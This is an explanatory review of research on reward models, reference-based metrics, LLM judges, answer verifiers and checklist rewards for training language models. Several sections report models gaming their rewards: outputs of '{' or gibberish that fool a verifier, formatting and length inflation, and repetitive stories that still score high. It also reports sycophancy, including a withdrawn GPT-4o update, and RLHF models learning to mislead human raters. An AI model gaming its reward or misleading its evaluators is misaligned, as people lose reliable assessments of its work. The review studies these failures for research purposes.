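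To show the separation, he collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite by keyword. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work on reward models or reinforcement learning. Sorting by keyword is crude, and a lack of citations doesn't prove that anyone repeated a mistake. The InstructGPT paper is a more concrete example, since it cites none of the earlier work on training text generators with reinforcement learning and doesn't evaluate its reward model.

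Gehrmann also tested COMETKiwi, a 2022 quality-estimation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher, and the benchmark's creators had concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods. The table shows the percentage of hard cases that COMETKiwi and the two models that had done best each got right.

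| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The small metric clearly scored best on translation into Chinese and came within a point of the best score on translation into German. On translation into English, it lost to both GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, by up to 18 points. Those two models are LLM judges, not reward models in the narrow sense, so the result mainly shows that the benchmark lacked an obvious baseline.

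In a second test, several LLMs judged whether 7,793 summaries were faithful to their articles. The best LLM's judgments had a correlation of 0.50 with human labels, while a metric trained on the same kind of data reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, although human raters had agreed on only 73%. If the two models make the same mistakes, a developer can't use one to catch the other's errors.

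Gehrmann thinks the fields should share methods but not merge. He argues that metrics and reward models can't replace each other, partly because of Goodhart's law. A metric needs a narrow, public definition so that organizations can compare results, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect one developer's policies, such as which requests to decline. He also warns that if everyone relied on the same few benchmarks, models would overfit to them.

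### How over-optimization grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper from OpenAI, measures the damage from optimizing too far against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored its outputs with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

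Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The two methods have different values of both. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

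For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, or a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. This means choosing from about 147 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain and move the peak to $d = 4$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

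Larger reward models allowed more optimization and a higher peak gold score. Their coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and for reinforcement learning only $\beta$ had to change. More data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

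The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, did less than expected. It worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Another remedy is to collect new judgments on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same total distance over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later experiments also found smaller gains with each round.

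DPO still has this problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

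Rubric-based rewards, which score an answer against a list of criteria, can fail in the same way. In one run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the score used for training rose to 72%.

The 2022 study found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more on average than

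$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, because the judgments contain too little information. The limit grows very slowly with more data. If $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit from about $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain from best-of-$n$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. The experiments used no human labels or reinforcement learning.

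In all these experiments, another model or an automatic score defined quality, so its judgments were correct by definition. Human judgments can be wrong, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names this difference as the main limitation of its method.

### Length and formatting

If raters tend to choose longer or better-formatted answers, a reward model will learn to give higher scores for length and formatting. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of formatting by deleting it from 18,537 answers and leaving all other text unchanged. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting both lowered it by 0.49. After 600 steps of training on this reward model, the language models averaged about 16 headers or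 bold phrases and 15 list markers per answer.

Developers often try to fix such a bias by editing the reward model. Wang and colleagues predicted the effects of an edit before training. If $f$ measures a feature, such as the number of headers, and $\Delta r$ is the change in an answer's reward after the edit, then

$$\text{change in average } f \approx \kappa\,\text{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

The covariance compares answers to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ depends on the amount of training. A feature therefore becomes more common if answers that contain it gain more reward than the others, even if the edit targeted something else.

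In 54 training runs with deliberately altered reward models, the formula predicted the right direction for all 20 changes on which its forecasts agreed across starting models. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length. A simpler forecast, based on how much deleting each feature lowered the reward, explained only 50% because it missed changes in length.

Some edits also caused problems with length. Two altered reward models gave more reward for closing summaries and less for headers. The language models trained on them wrote longer and longer answers, until 48% and 30% of them reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues excluded these runs from the percentages above, under a rule they had set in advance. The study used a small language model and measured quality with other reward models, so it doesn't show how readers would judge the answers.

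### Agreeing with users and persuading raters

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants. They also found that in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

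Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect in training. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.2 to an answer's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the chance that it is preferred to an otherwise equally good answer from 50% to only 55%. But if a GRPO group contains eight equally good answers and four agree with the user, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

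In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because it had made the model too sycophantic. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automatic evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

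Raters can also make mistakes when they don't want a particular answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading question, or a program it had written, was correct. Preference training made people more likely to judge the model's work correct, but it did not make the model better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

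Collecting more judgments from the same raters under the same time limit would reinforce these mistakes, because training favors whichever wrong answers they fail to catch. More time, better tools or raters with more expertise could help.

### Whose opinions a reward model reflects

Raters disagree on many questions because their values differ. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models from 2023 to see which groups' opinions they match best. The models scored every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

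How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. On a second dataset, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best. Some also gave higher scores to answers containing harmful stereotypes. Steering a reward model toward a particular group's views with a prompt wasn't enough to remove these biases.

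The overall figures may partly reflect how widely each reward model's scores are spread. If two answers score 0 and 1, the conversion gives them 27% and 73%. Doubling the scores changes this to 12% and 88%, even though the same answer still scores higher. The ranking of groups is more informative, but survey questions are quite different from most requests to a chatbot.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

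Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of human or machine judgments. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects answers on other tests. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87.

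Accuracy was a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO had reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the DPO version's level. But reward models built on a different base model did much worse, and some of the highest-scoring ones brought no improvement.

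Other studies also find a weak relationship between reward models' benchmark scores and training results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse training results among the top reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 for every language model, and negative in some settings.

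Part of the reason is that some errors do no harm. Shang and colleagues analyze a simple case in which an answer's logit grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.3 and 0.8, and the rest are bad answers with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rates are 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The model moves toward the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer's rate is then 0.020 and the mediocre one's is slightly negative, so the error helps.

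They therefore tried a measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer still scores below the average of the model's own answers. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was also below 0.4. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training results depend on how accurately a reward ranks the best answers, since training increasingly produces such answers. This fits the difference between the two uses of a reward model, because best-of-16 only chooses among the starting model's answers, while reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

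LLM judges have the same problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving. When RRM-32B was the judge, the reward rose steadily while the model's scores on general, science, coding and instruction tests collapsed. Lai and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, such as crediting an answer for its bulleted list when it was better because it was more sympathetic. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 40%. Two judges are too few to prove that the bad reasons caused the collapse.

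Training a judge to higher accuracy can make it a worse source of rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing with judges that only give a verdict. For creative writing, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight settings, language models trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher quality, as rated by a larger judge used as the standard. Training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy also produced a better model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

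That standard was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family, so it may have been biased toward models trained with verdict-only judges. With a different judge, those models won just 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the advantage. High scores also didn't guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a model trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. Training with larger judges generally produced better models, which agrees with the 2022 results on reward-model size.

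### Compared with a fixed reference

| Failure | Similarity to a fixed reference | Reward model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises while quality falls | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the errors and opinions of its source | The writers' | The raters' |
| Rewards needless length | Depends on the formula and the reference | Often |
| Rewards agreement with a mistaken user | Not above a correct reference | If raters favor agreement |
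| Gives a correct paraphrase a low score | Often, with overlap metrics | Less often |
| Can't prefer an answer to the reference | Yes | No |

Reward-model scores and reference-matching scores can both be over-optimized, though quality peaked sooner with ROUGE in Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-$n$ test. Both also depend on people who may share a false belief or represent only some users.

A fixed reference gives some protection against sycophancy, provided its writer isn't influenced by the user's opinion. Suppose a user insists that two medicines are safe together, and the reference is again "do not take these two medicines together". The answer "you are right these two medicines are safe together" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.5. Adding a persuasive argument would usually lower this score, because most of the extra words wouldn't match. The reference scores 1, and no answer can score higher, whether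 it is more flattering or better.

But this protection is reliable only for answers worded like the reference. "Combining them is dangerous so avoid it" still scores 0, so if a GRPO group contained only these two answers, training would favor the sycophantic one. A reward model would probably rank them correctly if its raters knew the medicines were dangerous together.

A reference can also limit response length, because padding usually lowers ROUGE-1 F1 and BLEU. A recall-only metric or a very long reference removes this limit.

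Matching a reference penalizes unfamiliar wording and limits quality to that of the reference. Training on preferences can remove both problems, which is how Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers could surpass their references.

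## Can a reference inform a judge instead of being text to match?

A reference-guided judge, an LLM judge that sees a reference while it decides, can take facts from the reference without requiring its wording. In the medicine example, it can accept "combining them is dangerous so avoid it" and reject "do take these two medicines together", even though ROUGE scores the second answer higher. The judge's accuracy depends partly on how the developer tells it to use the reference.

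### Telling the judge how to use the reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* compares prompts for judges that pick the better of two answers. The most accurate prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It instructs the judge to check both answers' facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and mark down extraneous content that goes beyond it. RefMatch instructs the judge to pick the answer more similar to the reference, but not to count shared words or formatting unless the answer also does what the user asked.

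The researchers tested these prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had chosen the better answer. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models acted as judges. In one adversarial dataset, the worse answer in each pair has some superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
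| Basic | No | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| The researchers' own | No | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference added | Yes | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Adding a reference with little guidance barely helped, so the instructions matter. Weak judges gained the most. Compared with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, RefEval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-14B's. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% when it judged with references it had written itself. A reference seems to help mainly by supplying something the judge lacks.

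RefEval doesn't fully remove the ceiling that similarity scores impose. If the reference doesn't mention bleeding, a judge could treat "because they can cause bleeding" as extraneous and prefer the less helpful answer.

### Training on the judge's choices

The researchers then used these judgments for training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5-7B model on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts, which cost about $40 to generate. Each fine-tuned model then wrote five new answers per prompt. A scorer picked the best and worst of the five, and the model learned from that pair with DPO. When the scorer was an LLM judge, the fine-tuned model acted as the judge and compared all ten pairs of its own answers.

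The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. All DPO runs for a given model start from the same fine-tuned version.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
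| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with a judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with a reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO with a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

ROUGE, BERTScore and the reference-guided judge used the same references, but the judge produced much better results, especially on AlpacaEval. The judge also did about as well as the reward model on Llama and somewhat better on Qwen. ROUGE still raised both models' Arena-Hard scores by about ten points, which fits Chang and colleagues' success with BLEU.

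Showing the judge a reference added about five points in three of the four columns. In the last, it added 2.3 points, which could be noise because each score has a margin of error of about two points. The method also depends on outside supervision, because a stronger model wrote the references.

To test how much the quality of the references matters, the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. Giving the judge these references raised the AlpacaEval score only from 42.6 to 44.4, but raised the Arena-Hard score from 41.7 to 58.3. Compared with using DeepSeek-V3's references, the AlpacaEval score was almost 29 points lower, while the Arena-Hard score was nearly the same. The paper doesn't explain why the two benchmarks differ, so it's hard to say how good the references need to be.

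The benefit also varied by task. References helped both models substantially on coding and math, but on creative tasks they helped Llama considerably and Qwen less. The researchers suggest that using a reference for open-ended work is harder and requires a more extensively trained model. Another possible reason is that one good story gives a judge little information about whether a very different one is also good.

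No people rated the trained models. A version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. These judges also gave DeepSeek-V3's own answers very high scores (84.8 and 94.9), so a model could raise its score by copying DeepSeek-V3's style, as the imitation models in Gudibande and colleagues' study did with ChatGPT's. A reference-guided judge may encourage such copying more than a judge without references does. But training with ROUGE also rewards resemblance to DeepSeek-V3's answers, and it led to much lower scores, so similar wording can't explain the whole gain.

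### Checking a final answer

In math and similar subjects, the reference can be just the final result, such as "12". An answer verifier then checks whether the model's result is equivalent to it. The verifier can be a set of hand-written rules or a language model, and it can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based verifiers accept wrong answers to math problems and reject right ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They used correctness labels from GPT-4o, which closely matched human labels. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right. But the verifiers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set, because rules miss equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The verifiers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more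 complicated results. On general science questions, one verifier recognized only 47% of right answers.

In GRPO, a false rejection can heavily penalize a correct answer. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right but the verifier rejects one because of its format. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so training discourages it because of its form, much as a ROUGE reward discourages a paraphrase.

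As a remedy, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six math tests before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 after training with the recheck added.

They then tried to improve the recheck by further training a small model as a verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the verifier now recognized 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and accepted a smaller proportion of the wrong ones. But when they used it as a reward, the reward score jumped after about 450 training steps, while the true share of right answers later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. The best version from this run averaged only 55.6.

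Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on deliberately meaningless answers. The specially trained verifier accepted near-empty answers like "{" 29.5% of the time, but xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted them only 0.2% of the time. When they trained with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's labels throughout. A large verifier isn't necessarily safe, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers 0.4% of the time but its math-specialized version accepted them 18.9% of the time. All these verifiers were given the correct answer, so a correct reference doesn't prevent reward hacking if the judge fails to use it.

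*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on a wider range of answers, including multiple choice and short text. Half of the 2,000 answers were right. A rule-based verifier labeled 67% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 86% on numbers but only 52% on text, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o reached 93%, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B reached 61%. Removing the reference lowered most models' accuracy by 5 to 19 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 94.0% to 75.8%.

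A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. People judged 709 of these wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on this set was 72.6%, hardly better than the 70.9% it would get by rejecting everything. The best verifiers reached 87.9%. Yan and colleagues also trained a model with several of these verifiers as the reward. Accurate verifiers clearly improved the model, while weak ones could make it worse.

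### Turning a reference into a checklist

When a question has many good answers, a developer can turn the reference into a checklist, often called a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave an LLM each question with its reference and had it write the criteria that a good answer should meet. Their medical and science checklists averaged 7.5 criteria, with labels for essential, important and optional points and for pitfalls to avoid. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

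$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In a second version, an LLM judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this second version and several alternatives, then tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

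| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with reference | 31.7% |
| LLM-written checklist, no reference | 32.0% |
| LLM-written checklist, with reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

A reference alone and a checklist alone each added about eight points to the judge's score, and the two together added 12. Even the checklist written without a reference outperformed the reference-guided score, though only by 0.3 points, a difference the paper calls significant. Checklists based on references did about as well as those written by people.

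HealthBench may favor this method because it also grades with checklists. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training reward and graded the trained models in the paper's main comparison. The checklist's advantage over a reference-guided score was small on a multiple-choice science test, which depends much less on a judge.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference in a separate test (37.2% with and without them). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that an LLM has trouble anticipating a model's most likely or most serious mistakes. This difficulty makes the method less useful for safety, where developers most want to penalize such mistakes.

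Checklists can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for problems with one answer and checklists for open-ended questions, which worked better than using either alone. It also describes checklists that penalize unsound steps in a math solution, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### Reward hacking with checklists

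Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories using a fixed checklist of 13 criteria, such as plot coherence and natural dialogue. Their results show what can happen when a model trains on a checklist for a long time, though this one didn't come from references. The checklist score rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that a stronger LLM preferred to the starting model's leveled off at around 55% to 65%.

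The trained model also repeated itself more, with a measure of repeated word sequences rising from 11.51 to 13.58. Some stories contained stray non-English tokens, and one of these stories had a string of symbols in the middle of its first sentence. None of the 13 criteria specifically covers repetition or stray symbols, so the model could get a high score despite both.

Motwani and colleagues tested a two-part remedy. First, a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Second, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally. With five criteria, for example, the four earlier ones get 1/8 each.

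They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the goal before the model over-optimizes the old one.

With both changes, the repetition measure fell to 7.52, below its level before training. The table shows how much each change contributed on stories and on HealthBench.

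| Reward | Stories preferred to the starting model's | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored separately for each answer | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Criteria added gradually, scored separately for each answer | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| All criteria at once, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not tested |
| Both changes | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Pairwise comparisons accounted for most of the gain on stories, while gradually adding criteria mattered more on health questions. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score health criteria reliably without a comparison because those criteria concern fairly concrete points, such as whether an answer lists side effects.

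Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. People didn't compare the new method with training on the fixed checklist, so the evidence for its advantage there comes only from automatic judges. The method also takes a lot of computation, since comparing every pair in a group of eight stories requires 28 comparisons for each criterion.

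### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

A reference can mislead a judge even if it contains no errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on finding errors in article summaries, and then a judge on assessing answers to factual questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right items and its accuracy on wrong items, so guessing scores about 0.5.

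| What the judge sees | Summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text to be judged | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The article or other source of facts | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |

On factual questions, the reference helped more than the source, partly because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognize. On summaries, the reference didn't help, because a sentence can be true to the article without appearing in a particular summary. When the judge had both the article and a reference summary, it seemed to rely mainly on the reference, which led it to mark correct sentences as wrong.

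RefEval still helped on open-ended requests, perhaps because it compares two answers. A bias against content that isn't in the reference can count against both answers, so the judge may still pick the better one. A judge that labels each answer separately has no second answer to offset the bias.

A judge given a wrong reference may follow it or overrule it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with different answers and told judges to grade against those. Judges tended to ignore a new reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the new reference agreed with their training, they graded about as accurately as with the original, so they were able to follow the grading instructions. Overruling a reference is useful if the reference is mistaken, but harmful if the reference is right and the judge's training is outdated, for instance after medical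 guidelines change.

A judge can also create a faulty reference itself. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered the question, then used their own answer as the reference. Their judgments improved when that answer was right and got worse when it was wrong.

A judge can therefore overrule a wrong reference only if it has learned something that contradicts the reference. References are most useful on topics the judge has learned little about, but those are also the topics where it is least able to detect a mistake.

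Qwen3-8B's results in *VerifyBench* give a rough idea of how many wrong references a judge can tolerate. Suppose it always follows the reference. On a question with one right and one wrong answer, a wrong reference would make it reject the right answer. If it also rejects the wrong one, its accuracy on that question is 50%. When a share $a$ of references is right, its overall accuracy is

$$94a + 50(1-a)$$

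This is higher than the 75.8% it achieves without references if $a$ is more than about 0.59, so by that measure even a set of references with many errors can be better than none.

For training, however, the kind of error in a reference matters as much as the number of errors. If a reference contains a random mistake that no sampled answer repeats, a strict verifier gives every answer 0 and GRPO makes no update. A common misconception does more damage because some sampled answers may repeat it. If the reference says that coughing can stop a heart attack and two of eight answers agree, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct answers get −0.58.

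A checklist can contain the same kind of error. In an example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference recommends a dose of about 150 mEq, and the checklist makes that dose an essential criterion. If the reference were wrong, an answer with the right dose that met every other criterion would score 0.81 under the formula above, while an answer that repeated the wrong dose and didn't explain why treatment should begin with a partial correction would score 0.87.

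Correcting a few references can help. For the adversarial pairs in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, an expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's 319 references without seeing the answers to be judged. This raised the accuracy of all four judges tested with RefEval by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The researchers had chosen pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy could hardly fall, but the other three judges also improved. A developer with some human preference judgments could likewise start by checking the references where the judge and the human raters disagree.
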